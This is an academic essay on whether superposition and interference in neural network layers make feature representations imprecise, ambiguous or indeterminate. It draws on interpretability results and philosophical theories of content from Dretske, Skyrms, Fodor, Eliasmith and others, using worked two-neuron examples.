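The closest study is probably *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021). It measured how well random groups of neurons from the last hidden layer of image classifiers could classify images without retraining. Once a group was large enough, its error approached a floor, and the gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons. In a ten-category classifier, this began at about 100 of the layer's 512 neurons.

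A group of neurons this size could also reconstruct the activity of the whole layer almost perfectly with a linear readout, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated across neurons. This pattern appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they classified all their training images correctly. But the layer's activity varied along only about 12 dimensions, though it has 512 neurons. This redundancy is the opposite of packing many features into few neurons. The errors were also in classification and in reconstructing other neurons' activity, so they do not show how precisely the layer represents any one feature.

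A test for superposition could start with a feature that takes many values, such as an object's position in an image. Researchers would collect inputs that share a position but vary in everything else, and repeat this for several positions. They would then split a random sample of the layer's neurons in two and calculate the covariance of the two halves' errors for each position. Repeating this with larger samples, and then with wider networks trained on the same task, would help separate the possible causes. The predictions below follow from the earlier linear calculations.

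| Source of error | Covariance as the sample grows | Covariance in wider networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous inputs | Settles at a positive value | Stays about the same |
| Correlated features that share a direction | Settles at a positive value | Falls if the features get separate directions |
| Independent features with random or evenly spread directions | Zero on average, or negative | Zero on average, or negative |
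| Rounding or other noise private to each neuron | Zero | Zero |

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the two halves would share an error with a standard deviation of 0.23, however many neurons the sample contained. Widening the network might help. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular as the layer grew, while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped at the width where this happened. The covariance might therefore fall at different widths for different features.

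The readouts' errors need to be measured on a graded scale, because simple accuracy can reach its maximum too easily. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear readouts of 164 concepts had a median accuracy of 99.8 per cent at the first checkpoint after training began, so there were almost no errors to compare.

As with recorded neurons, each readout also needs its own training examples. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that training pairs of linear readouts on separate examples reduced the correlation between their errors by 0.043 for one common type of readout and made almost no difference for another.

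Labeling mistakes would also create a shared error. If people had marked an object's position slightly wrong, both readouts would appear to miss it in the same direction, and adding neurons would not reduce the error. A sensible first trial would therefore use an artificial task with exactly known feature values. Researchers could then add ambiguity to the inputs or correlations between the features and check that the test can distinguish the two.

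## Does interference make a feature's information imprecise, ambiguous or indeterminate?

If two readouts of a layer share an error, some information about the feature is missing. Whether the activity is still about that feature is a question for the philosophy of mind. According to informational theories of content, a state is about whatever it carries information about, as a tree's rings carry information about its age. These theories differ on how much information is enough, so they have different implications for noisy and superposed states.

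Noise and interference can leave information incomplete in several ways:

- Imprecision: the activity fixes which feature is present but narrows its value only to a range. A large population with differential noise of 1° indicates an orientation near 45°, but not exactly 45°.
- Ambiguity: the activity fits different combinations of features. In a collision, feature i alone might produce the same activity as features j and k together.
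- Non-identifiability: the activity across all inputs fits more than one set of feature directions, so the data do not settle what the features are.

Imprecision and ambiguity both reduce determinacy, the degree to which a state's information fixes one feature and one value. Philosophers who call content indeterminate often make the stronger claim that nothing settles what the state represents.

Differential noise causes only imprecision, but interference can cause either imprecision or ambiguity. Many small overlaps add up to an error that makes the feature's value imprecise, as ordinary noise would. A probable collision instead makes it ambiguous which features are present.

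### One activation with two possible causes

Suppose two neurons store three features, each of which is on for 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Feature j raises the first neuron's activity by 1, feature k raises the second neuron's by 1, and feature i raises both by 1. The activity (1, 1) then has two possible causes: i alone, or j and k together without i. Their probabilities are 0.05 × 0.95² and 0.05² × 0.95, so when the layer is at (1, 1), the cause is i with probability 0.95 and the pair with probability 0.05. Every other activity identifies all three features exactly. (This example and the calculations based on it do not come from the philosophical literature.)

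The usual measure of precision, d′, barely reflects the problem. Half the sum of the two neurons' activities is an unbiased linear readout of feature i, with a d′ of about 6.5 between "off" and "on". If the errors were Gaussian, this readout would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. But whenever the layer is at (1, 1), there is a one in 20 chance that feature i is off.

If the features could take any value from 0 to 1, the same activity would be imprecise as well as ambiguous. It would fit i at 0.7 with j and k both at 0.3, or i at 0.2 with j and k both at 0.8, and so on.

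Suppose also that a neuron in the next layer fires when, and only when, the activity is (1, 1). What does its firing represent?

### Information as certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the strictest account of information in a 1981 book. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines a signal r as carrying the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

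where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. Any equivocation, meaning uncertainty about the source that remains after the signal arrives, removes that information.

By this definition, the activity (1, 1) carries the information that either feature i is on or both j and k are, but not the information that i is on. Only the activities (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) carry that information, and they occur only when j or k is on as well as i. The layer therefore lacks the information that i is on whenever i is on by itself, which is 90 per cent of the times it is on.

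The information a signal carries can depend on what the receiver already knows. In Dretske's example, a chess player learns that an opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that other pieces block all but one of the remaining squares, the same message reveals where the knight is. Likewise, if a later layer already has the information that j is off, perhaps through a skip connection, then for that layer (1, 1) does carry the information that i is on.

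Dretske excludes some conceivable sources of error. A voltmeter's spring might suddenly weaken, but we normally treat the spring as a fixed part of the channel and give that possibility a probability of zero. But a rare possibility can still be relevant. Dretske imagines someone who sees Jimmy come home, when it could have been his twin, Johnny. Even if Johnny rarely comes home so early, the observer does not know that it is Jimmy as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility. In the two-neuron layer, j and k come on together without i about once in 421 inputs, with every part working normally, so this possibility is more like Johnny coming home early than like the spring weakening.

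Imprecise information also fails Dretske's test, which requires certainty, if the differential noise is Gaussian. A large population's activity can then make it 99.7 per cent probable that an edge lies within 3° of the best estimate, but never certain, so strictly it carries no information that the edge is in that range. The same is true of a population without a ceiling on its information, because a finite number of neurons with independent Gaussian noise also leaves some doubt. But if the shared noise never exceeded 1°, a large enough population could carry the information that the edge was within 1° of the estimate. Whether a signal passes the test therefore depends on whether large errors are possible, and hardly at all on the size of the typical error.

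Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. If a probability of 0.95 were enough, a layer could carry the information that each of 40 features was on without carrying the information that all of them were. With independent errors, the probability that all 40 were on would be only 13 per cent. His xerox principle also requires a copy of a copy to preserve the original information, but if each of ten stages is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time. Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would let a signal carry information without being enough for knowledge. If a bag contains 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from that alone that a ball drawn from it is red.

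In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes accepts the first two consequences but denies that they are objections. A conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises should be less certain than any one of them, and people expect information to decay as it passes from one source to another. He adds that scientists report measurements of continuous quantities with standard errors, and that no particle counter detects every particle. By Dretske's standard, such experiments would convey no information, which Suppes finds absurd.

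This objection is especially strong for population codes, in which some noise is normal. Dretske says that an instrument can count as noiseless "given certain tolerances", so he could say that a population carries the information that an edge is between 42° and 48°. But someone would have to choose the tolerance, and Dretske's third argument was that any threshold below certainty is arbitrary. The certainty condition may suit a theory of knowledge, but it implies that most neural activity carries no information about a stimulus, even when it indicates that stimulus very well.

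### Information in degrees

Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, replaced the demand for certainty with changes in probability. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, explains the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. A call might make it more probable that an eagle is nearby and less probable that a snake is. For each possible state of the world S, Skyrms calculates

log₂ [P(S | signal) / P(S)],

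which is positive if the signal makes S more probable, negative if it makes S less probable, and −∞ if it rules S out. The full list of these numbers is the signal's informational content. According to *The flow of information in signaling games*, which presents this approach, informational content generalises the traditional idea of propositional content. A signal has propositional content when it rules out at least one state, and that content is the disjunction of the states that remain: "S₁ or S₂ or …".

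The three features have eight possible on-and-off combinations. For the activity (1, 1), the entries for "i alone" and "j and k without i" are both 4.4 bits, and the other six are −∞. The two finite entries are equal because both combinations always produce this activity, so observing it multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, about 21. The 95 to 5 split comes entirely from how common the combinations were beforehand. The propositional content is "i alone, or j and k without i". Birch points out that such content can never be false, because it includes every state in which the signal sometimes occurs.

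The result also depends on which states we distinguish. If the only states are "i on" and "i off", the two entries are 4.2 and −4.2 bits. The activity then rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content. Birch acknowledges that choosing the relevant states is difficult outside simple models.

Marius Usher's theory seems at first to favour feature i. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, according to a measure based on mutual information. In the formal version, which Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out and criticise, a signal R represents S if

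- R is more probable given S than given any other candidate, and
- S is more probable given R than given any other signal.

The first comparison is of how reliably the signal responds to each cause, not how probable each cause is given the signal. Usher (2004) argues for this in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* on the grounds that a vulnerable animal may often signal danger when there is none. Suppose danger is present 1 per cent of the time, and a neuron fires on 90 per cent of dangerous occasions and 10 per cent of safe ones. Eleven out of twelve firings are then false alarms, but the neuron still responds most reliably to danger, so it represents danger.

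This aspect of the theory causes trouble in a collision. The neuron that detects (1, 1) always fires for i alone and for the pair alone, so the first comparison is a tie and the neuron represents neither. If we instead compare "i is on" with "j and k are both on", regardless of the other features, the pair comes out ahead, because the neuron fires on 95 per cent of inputs with the pair and 90 per cent of inputs with i. The pair then fails the second comparison, because the activity (2, 2) is a surer sign that j and k are both on. So the neuron would not represent feature i, even though there is a 95 per cent chance that i is on when the neuron fires.

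In *Neurosemantics and categories*, Eliasmith (2005) offers the most natural account of imprecision. He distinguishes the thing a neural state is about (its referent) from the set of properties the state ascribes to that thing (its content). The referent is the set of causes outside the nervous system on which the neurons' responses depend most strongly across all stimulus conditions. The content comes from the decoder, the rule for recovering properties of the referent from the neurons' activity.

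Statistical dependence comes in degrees, and Eliasmith takes its strength to be the precision of the representation. He imagines someone who sees a black dog and, once it has gone, has to match its colour to samples of slightly different blacks. The person will eventually choose the wrong sample, but it would be odd to conclude that they misrepresented the dog all along. Eliasmith says that representations are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. On this view, a population with limiting noise of 1° represents the edge's orientation, but not very finely.

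Ambiguity is harder for this theory to handle because more than one cause could be the referent. The table gives the mutual information between the neuron's firing and each candidate cause, which measures how strongly the firing depends on that cause.

| Possible cause of the firing | Mutual information with the firing | Probability when the neuron fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i alone | 0.252 bits | 95% |
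| j and k, without i | 0.011 bits | 5% |
| Either of these | 0.276 bits | 100% |

Feature i does far better than the pair, but "either of these" does best of all.

### One feature or a disjunction?

Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) identified this difficulty in causal theories of content generally, and philosophers call it the disjunction problem. Suppose a signal is usually caused by S but sometimes by T. We would like to say that the signal means S and is false when T causes it. But the signal correlates better with "S or T" than with S, so if the best correlation fixes the content, the signal means "S or T" and is never false. Birch gives the real example of vervet monkeys, which sometimes make their leopard alarm call when they see a cheetah.

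In the two-neuron layer, (1, 1) could mean "i, or j and k", which would be true every time, or it could mean "i", which would be wrong one time in 20.

Dretske looked for the answer in learning. A child who learns the concept of a bird, with a teacher's corrections, develops an internal structure that responds to birds. If an aeroplane later activates this structure, the child falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird, because the structure developed to carry information about birds. Fodor objected that no clear moment separates learning a concept from using it. He also argued that an aeroplane would have activated the structure during learning, had one appeared, so the learned correlation was with "bird or aeroplane". If the structure means "bird" because the teacher would have corrected the mistake, then the teacher's intentions determine its content, and the theory has not explained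 content in terms of information.

A network's training makes this worse, because the training data would probably include the pair. In a million examples, j and k would come on without i about 2,400 times. According to Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, theories that base content on an agent's learning or evolutionary history have persistently struggled to give states determinate contents while still allowing them to misrepresent.

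Eliasmith answers the disjunction problem by comparing how strongly a cause is related to different signals. A cat may occasionally activate someone's "dog" neurons, but over all conditions that cat has a stronger relation to the person's "cat" neurons, so the "dog" neurons do not refer to it. This answer works only if the rival cause is more strongly related to another signal. In the two-neuron layer, the pair without i always produces the activity (1, 1), so no other readout of that layer could depend more strongly on the pair. The answer would work if another part of the network detected the pair separately.

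Eliasmith also prefers to describe representations with variables that are useful in science, such as position rather than position squared. This preference might exclude an odd disjunction such as "i, or j and k". But we would then be choosing i for its scientific usefulness rather than its statistical dependence, which is weaker than the disjunction's.

Fodor later proposed a different solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory. Roughly, a cat can cause the thought "dog" only because dogs cause it, while dogs would cause it even if cats did not. The two-neuron layer has no such asymmetry. If we cut feature i's connections, j and k would still produce (1, 1), and if we cut theirs, i would still produce it.

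Birch's own solution uses the information a signal would carry at the nearest "separating equilibrium", roughly the nearest stable arrangement in which different states of the world receive different signals. A wider layer could separate i from the pair, but (1, 1) might then be assigned to either, so the answer depends on how we measure nearness.

Artiga and Sebastián describe two cases that show why probabilities alone may not determine what a state represents. The human eye has three types of colour receptor, and each adds up light from many wavelengths. Two different mixtures of light can therefore produce identical responses, which is a collision in a three-channel code. Artiga and Sebastián say that the resulting visual state represents either mixture. In their other case, a predator may respond in the same way to honeybees and to drone flies, which are harmless but look like honeybees.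 The flies may even outnumber the bees. But the predator's state seems to represent bees and misrepresent the flies, because otherwise avoiding the flies would make no sense.

In both cases, different causes have the same effect, but one state seems to have a disjunctive content and the other seems to be mistaken. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that theories of content need something more than statistical dependence, such as a state's function. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, likewise identify circumstances in which natural selection favours a belief with the content "X" over one with "X or Y".

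Fodor had already noticed that what something represents in such cases depends heavily on its function. A thermometer's column represents air temperature because that is what the thermometer is for measuring. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket depends on both the air temperature and the person's body temperature, but the coin isn't for measuring either, so nothing makes one of them its real content and the other a source of error. By itself, the activity (1, 1) is like the coin. If the rest of the network uses it as a sign of feature i, it becomes more like the thermometer, and there is a reason to call the pair a source of error.

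That error would not be a malfunction, because every part of the two-neuron layer works in the same way whether the cause is i or the pair. In Fodor's 1984 account, a state has to be true if its mechanism is working normally. Usher's view fits this case better, because he treats misrepresentation as a normal result of sorting inputs under uncertainty. He attributes the uncertainty to noisy processing in the brain, but a deterministic network can make the same kind of mistake without noise.

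### When the features themselves are in doubt

So far we have assumed that i, j and k really are the features. Someone who saw only the layer's activity might describe it with two features, one per neuron, each taking the value 0, 1 or 2. In that description, (1, 1) means that both features have the value 1, so there is no collision.

The two neurons are active together on 5.2 per cent of inputs, but only about 1 per cent would be expected if they represented two independent features. A third feature that drives both neurons would explain the excess, but so would two features that tend to occur together.

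In some cases, no amount of data about the activity would be enough to identify the features that produced it. For example, three independent Gaussian features with variance 1, in directions 120° apart in a plane, produce a circular cloud of activity with a variance of 1.5 in every direction. Two independent Gaussian features at right angles, each with variance 1.5, produce exactly the same cloud, so we cannot even tell from the activity how many features there are. Sparsity, which can make collisions improbable, also makes features easier to identify, because on many inputs only one feature is active and the activity then lies along that feature's direction.

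Sparse autoencoders can score well on the standard tests even if the features they find are not the network's own. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests.

Doubt about which features a pattern of activity represents usually reflects ignorance rather than indeterminate content. On informational theories, the candidate contents are things in the world, such as dogs, rather than entries in a dictionary of directions. A researcher who knows which texts mention a dog can measure how the activity differs between those texts and others, and can change the activity to see how the network's output responds. The content would be indeterminate only if several sets of features fitted all the relevant facts, including the results of these tests, equally well.

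Statistical dependence has another difficulty, even if the features are known. In a deterministic network, the exact input fixes the activity, so the activity usually depends more strongly on the pattern of pixels or words than on any dog. Artiga and Sebastián raise this problem for brains, where early visual activity predicts later activity better than the object does. They point out that Eliasmith excludes causes inside the nervous system but not the light that reaches the eye. With or without interference, we need a further principle to establish that the activity represents the dog rather than the input.

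Philosophers had earlier doubted whether networks that store many things in the same place contain separate representations at all. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. Its knowledge was spread over all its weights, and each weight contributed to many judgements. They argued that no distinct part of the network stored any one sentence, so it made no sense to ask whether that piece of knowledge had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. Tim van Gelder's 1991 essay *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* treated superposition, the use of the same resources to represent different items, as the central idea of distributed representation.

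The philosopher Andy Clark replied that separate states might appear at a higher level of description. For example, a network's activity patterns might fall into groups that correspond to meaningful categories, even if no single weight or neuron does.

The 1990 argument concerned facts stored in weights, whereas this question concerns features in activity. Features that share neurons can still have separate effects, because a later layer can often respond to one feature and ignore another. In the two-neuron layer, doubt about which feature caused an effect is justified only at (1, 1). There, i and the pair produce exactly the same activity, so nothing in the layer itself makes it true that one rather than the other caused what happens next.

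### From a ceiling to indeterminacy

Information-limiting noise might seem to make content indeterminate, because if no number of neurons could specify a stimulus exactly, then the population represents no exact stimulus.

One weakness is that the ceiling on information can be very high. Le and Wei's lowest estimate of limiting noise in mouse visual cortex was 0.26°. With that much noise, an observer could tell apart two edges that differ by 1° about 97 per cent of the time. A state with this level of noise leaves open a small range of orientations, but it is clearly about orientation and rules out nearly all the others.

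The argument also has an implausible consequence for real populations, which all have finitely many neurons. For example, 100 neurons with independent noise could have a typical error of 1°, while 10,000 neurons with shared noise have a typical error of 1.005°. Adding neurons could bring the first error as close to zero as we like but would barely reduce the second, because the larger population has almost reached the ceiling set by its shared noise. Their present estimates are still almost equally precise, so it is hard to see why only the larger population should have indeterminate content.

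Activity can leave a range of possible values open and still indicate something definite. If it makes it 68 per cent probable that the edge is within 1° of 45°, that is a definite fact about the activity, and it would be a different fact if the range were 2°. Isaac (2018) bases content on patterns in probability distributions, and Skyrms's lists of probability changes are definite in the same way. On these theories, noise changes the content without making it indeterminate. If content had to name a single value, the content here would be indeterminate, but so would the content of almost every measurement of a continuous quantity.

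A more serious worry is that the probabilities depend on which inputs we count. If each of the three features were on for 30 per cent of inputs instead of 5, the activity (1, 1) would indicate feature i with a probability of only 70 per cent, even though the network and its activity would be the same. Features may well be more common in one collection of text than in another, and it is not obvious whether the probabilities should be based on the training data, the inputs the network receives in use or some other set. Skyrms uses frequencies in a population, which Birch finds reasonable for the infinite populations of his models but more doubtful for finite ones.

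If nothing determines which inputs to count, the probabilities are indeterminate, partly because of interference. When only one combination of features can produce an activity, that activity indicates the combination with certainty, however common or rare the combination is.

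## Does the information depend on the readout that uses it?

The amount of information can depend on the readout. In the earlier neuron with two opposite features, each on for 5 per cent of inputs, the best linear readout recovers 50 per cent of feature 1's variance and a rectified readout recovers 95 per cent. The neuron is the same in both cases, so it isn't obvious which figure measures how much information its activity carries.

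One answer is that information is a relation between the activity and the world, so the best possible readout measures it. Another is that information should count only if some limited class of readouts can extract it. A third is that content depends on what later parts of the system actually do with the activity.

### The best possible readout

Dretske and Skyrms define information through the probabilities of states of the world given a signal. Neither definition depends on how hard those probabilities are to work out. On this view, the 50 per cent figure reflects a weakness of linear readouts, not a lack of information in the neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear readout does not show that a feature is absent.

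The best possible readout is too permissive a test of what a layer represents. Because processing cannot add information, the pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about whether it shows a dog as any later layer that a network computes from them. If information were all that mattered, the pixels would represent the dog at least as well as the later layer. The neuroscientist Romain Brette raises the same problem for brains in *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*. He asks why the visual cortex would devote so many neurons to information that the retina already has, and concludes that the form of the information matters as well as its amount.

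A defender of this view can reply that other statistical measures distinguish early stages from late ones. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define two of them from the mutual information I(s; r) between a feature s and a response r. Sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is I(s; r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature explains. Sensitivity can only stay the same or fall along a chain of processing, but specificity can rise.

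The neuron with two opposite features shows the difference. The table compares its activity with the output of a second neuron that replaces negative values with zero. (The figures are a new calculation, not Pohl and colleagues'.)

| Measure for feature 1 | Original neuron | After rectification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 91% |
| Specificity | 48% | 95% |
| Variance recovered by the best linear readout | 50% | 95% |

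Rectification loses some information about feature 1, but too little to show in the table. It makes the response far more specific because it discards the signal from feature 2.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the readout part of the definition. They start with a set V of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Each rule takes an observation x and returns a probability distribution for the unknown quantity Y. The observer's uncertainty, H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the true value. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing. Usable information is the difference:

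I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, the measure is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the measure is the variance of Y multiplied by the fraction of that variance that the best linear readout recovers. The 50 and 91 per cent figures for the same neuron therefore belong to one family of measures, with different choices of V.

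Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in a code that an eavesdropper could break only with unlimited computing power. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but give the eavesdropper almost no usable information. Decrypting them creates usable information without adding mutual information. Rectification does the same for a linear readout, on a smaller scale. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also warns that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

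This explains why a later layer can be better than the pixels, but small differences in the choice of V can matter a great deal. Logistic regression, a common way to read features from networks, takes a weighted sum and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. For the neuron with two opposite features, a steep enough curve gives a probability near 1 when the activity is 1, near 0 when it is −1, and 1 in 362 when it is 0. Those are the correct probabilities, so logistic regression can extract essentially all the Shannon information about feature 1, even though it uses only one weighted sum. (This calculation is not in Xu and colleagues' paper.) A "linear" readout can therefore extract half of the information or nearly all of it, depending on whether its output passes through such a curve.

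The encrypted messages also suggest that usable information is not the same as content. A message is still about the enemy's plans when an eavesdropper lacks the computing power to decrypt it, because the enemy's allies have the key. Content seems to depend on the intended reader's ability to read the message, not that of an arbitrary class of readers.

In some populations, the choice of readout makes little difference. When Rumyantsev and colleagues decoded two gratings from mouse visual cortex, readouts that ignored the correlations between neurons did nearly as well as the best linear readout, so a brain that never learned those correlations would lose little information. The noise covariance was similar for both gratings, so they also expected little benefit from a nonlinear readout, and a test with a quadratic readout supported this.

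The algebra of differential correlations helps explain this. If Σ₀ is the covariance of the rest of the noise, adding ε f′f′ᵀ changes the best weights from Σ₀⁻¹f′ to Σ₀⁻¹f′/(1 + εI₀). All the weights shrink by the same factor, so taking the limiting noise into account does not improve the readout.

### What the rest of the system does with it

The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the part of a system that responds to a signal the signal's consumer. On her account, roughly, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that natural selection or learning favoured. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

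Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines this emphasis on use with information. It argues that an internal state has content only if it bears an exploitable relation to something in the world, such as a correlation, and the system uses that relation to perform a task function. Task functions are roughly outcomes that a system reliably produces because evolution or learning has favoured them. A correlation that the system never uses therefore gives the state no content. The relation is also necessary because, without it, the way the system uses the state would not explain how the system succeeds.

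For a trained network, this means examining the layers that respond to an activation instead of the layer that produces it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the later layers' weights to reduce the network's errors, so we can ask which fact about the input makes their response to an activation reduce those errors. The answer might settle some ambiguities that probabilities don't resolve, although training can also leave a network with responses that never reduced its errors.

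If content depends on the readout, two identical layers can have different contents. Their activity could have the same statistical relation to the world, yet represent a dog in one network and nothing in the other, because the later layers differ. Anyone who thinks content depends only on a layer's state will find this hard to accept. It is less strange if we compare a layer to a word, whose meaning depends on how people use it.

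### Decodable by an experimenter, or used by the brain?

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence of what those patterns represent. The inference seems reasonable for linear decoders because a single neuron could take a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear decoder might stand in for the brain's own readout.

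Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are greedy, meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Researchers can decode the orientation of a grating from brain scans of V1, even though each point in a typical scan covers a block of tissue more than 2 mm across, which is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that prefer different orientations. Some of the competing explanations involve large-scale biases across V1 or responses to the edges of the stimulus. The decoder may be using one of these rather than the code that the neurons use.

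High accuracy does not solve the problem. In one cited study, a decoder reached 86 per cent accuracy in V1 but only 65 per cent in V5, an area that specialises in motion. Low accuracy does not show that information is absent, either. Scans of certain face-selective areas in monkeys did not reveal which face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons showed that the information was present.

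Decoding can also succeed when the decoder looks for a format that the representation does not use. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because the two systems map onto each other, so it does not show that the decimal features were binary.

Brette (2018) goes further in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* He argues that a neural code describes what an experimenter could infer from neural activity, and that the experimenter already knows the stimulus, while the animal has only its own neural activity. A correlation is not enough for a code, because heart cells also fire faster when an animal runs, and few people would say that the heart encodes running speed.

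Some commentators on the 2018 article accepted that neuroscientists often ask what an experimenter can decode, and proposed asking what the brain could decode instead. Brette (2019) answers in *Neural coding* that the brain does not literally decode anything, since it never turns its activity back into an orientation or a speed. If one part of the brain had to read a representation in another, we would have to explain how the first part understands what it reads, and so on without end.

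Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend coding as a way of breaking a complicated system into parts. They argue that a group of neurons can have the function of encoding something, just as the heart has the function of circulating blood and the kidneys of cleaning it, even though the goals these functions serve belong to the whole animal. Brette also objects that causation in the brain is circular and doesn't run from encoder to decoder. Barack and Jaegle reply that a chain of simple steps can approximate a circular system well.

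Both sides could accept experiments that test whether the information is used. Pohl and colleagues list functionality, meaning that later processes use the information, as a separate dimension of representation that statistics alone can't establish. An area might carry information about a stimulus only because activity spills into it from elsewhere. The strongest evidence of use comes from changing the activity directly. When Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that preferred one direction of motion, monkeys more often reported motion in that direction. Damage to the same area impaired the perception of motion.

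When researchers can't intervene directly, behaviour offers weaker evidence. In one brain-imaging study, two areas carried information about the category of a shape, but this information was stronger during correct answers in only one of them. Ritchie and colleagues think that predicting correct answers is still not enough to show that the brain uses an area's information, because that information can correlate with what the brain uses without being its source. They prefer tests based on a psychological model, which might predict that people respond faster when the activity lies further from the boundary between two categories. Experiments have found this pattern.

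### Six kinds of claim about a feature

Researchers who study artificial networks can intervene on any neuron, so they have less excuse for stopping at decoding. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims a researcher might make about a feature.

| Claim | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Representation | Some readout predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activity |
| Accessibility | A stated class of readouts recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
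| Identification | The feature's direction can be worked out from samples of activity, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activity |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of new changes that it was not fitted to |

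If the best readout measures information, we only have to show that the network represents the feature, or that the feature is accessible when any readout is allowed. For usable information, the feature must be accessible to a particular class of readouts. If information depends on use, we must show at least that the network causally uses the feature, and probably also explain why it came to use the feature that way.

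A claim on the list doesn't always imply the ones above it. Readouts can recover feature values even when the data don't determine the features' directions, and a reconstruction can preserve a network's behaviour without matching how the network computes it.

A feature can be readable from a network even if the network doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues on networks with one layer of random weights. In suitable networks of this kind, a linear readout can detect whether any given pair of features is on together, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. Nobody trained these networks to detect pairs, so finding the same ability in a trained network would not show that training produced it, let alone that later layers rely on it.

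A network can also use a feature that no readout can recover accurately. Suppose the earlier neuron has two rare features in the same direction, and the next layer needs only the number of them that are on. The neuron's activity gives this count exactly, and turning feature 1 on always raises the count by 1. The network therefore uses feature 1, but no readout of the neuron can recover more than half of that feature's variance. (This example is not from the survey.) A test of accessibility would reject feature 1, although a test of causal deployment would accept it.

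Shi and colleagues also describe a causal test in a small trained network with 50 neurons, where each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Researchers transplanted the activity pattern of one feature to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature. This is good evidence that the shared neurons carried features with distinct effects on the output. Language models are much harder to test this way because their features are unknown.

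### One activation, two next layers

A layer with two neurons can show where the three answers part. The first neuron stores "dog" and "boat" in opposite directions, so it is at 1 for a dog alone, −1 for a boat alone and 0 for both or neither. The second stores "cat" and "piano" in the same way. Each feature is on for 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. The network's task is to detect whether there is an animal. (This case and its figures are original to this comparison.)

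Consider the activity (1, −1). Only one combination of features produces it: a dog and a piano, with no boat and no cat.

In network A, the next neuron adds the two activities and gets 0 for a dog with a piano, for a cat with a boat, and when nothing is present. Given only that the sum is 0, the probability that an animal is present is about 1 per cent, although the activity (1, −1) guarantees one. Different weights would not solve the problem. The activity (0, 0) lies exactly midway between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so any weighted sum that scores one of these above (0, 0) must score the other below it. No threshold on a weighted sum can therefore detect both the dog with the piano and the cat with the boat without also responding when nothing is present.

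In network B, the next layer rectifies the activities before adding them. The activity (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which sums to 1. The sum is 1 only when there is exactly one uncancelled animal. A boat can still cancel a dog, but only one dog in 20 appears with a boat.

If we measure information by the best possible readout, then in both networks (1, −1) carries the information that there is a dog. It even meets Dretske's requirement of certainty. Network A has this information in its first layer and discards it in the next.

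On the usable-information view, the information in a layer depends on the class of readouts considered, not on the network the layer belongs to. The best linear readout predicts 0.1 animals for both (1, −1) and (0, 0). Over all inputs, it recovers half the variance in the number of animals, while a rectified readout recovers 95 per cent. Xu and colleagues' measure is also an average over inputs, so it does not by itself determine what a single activation is about.

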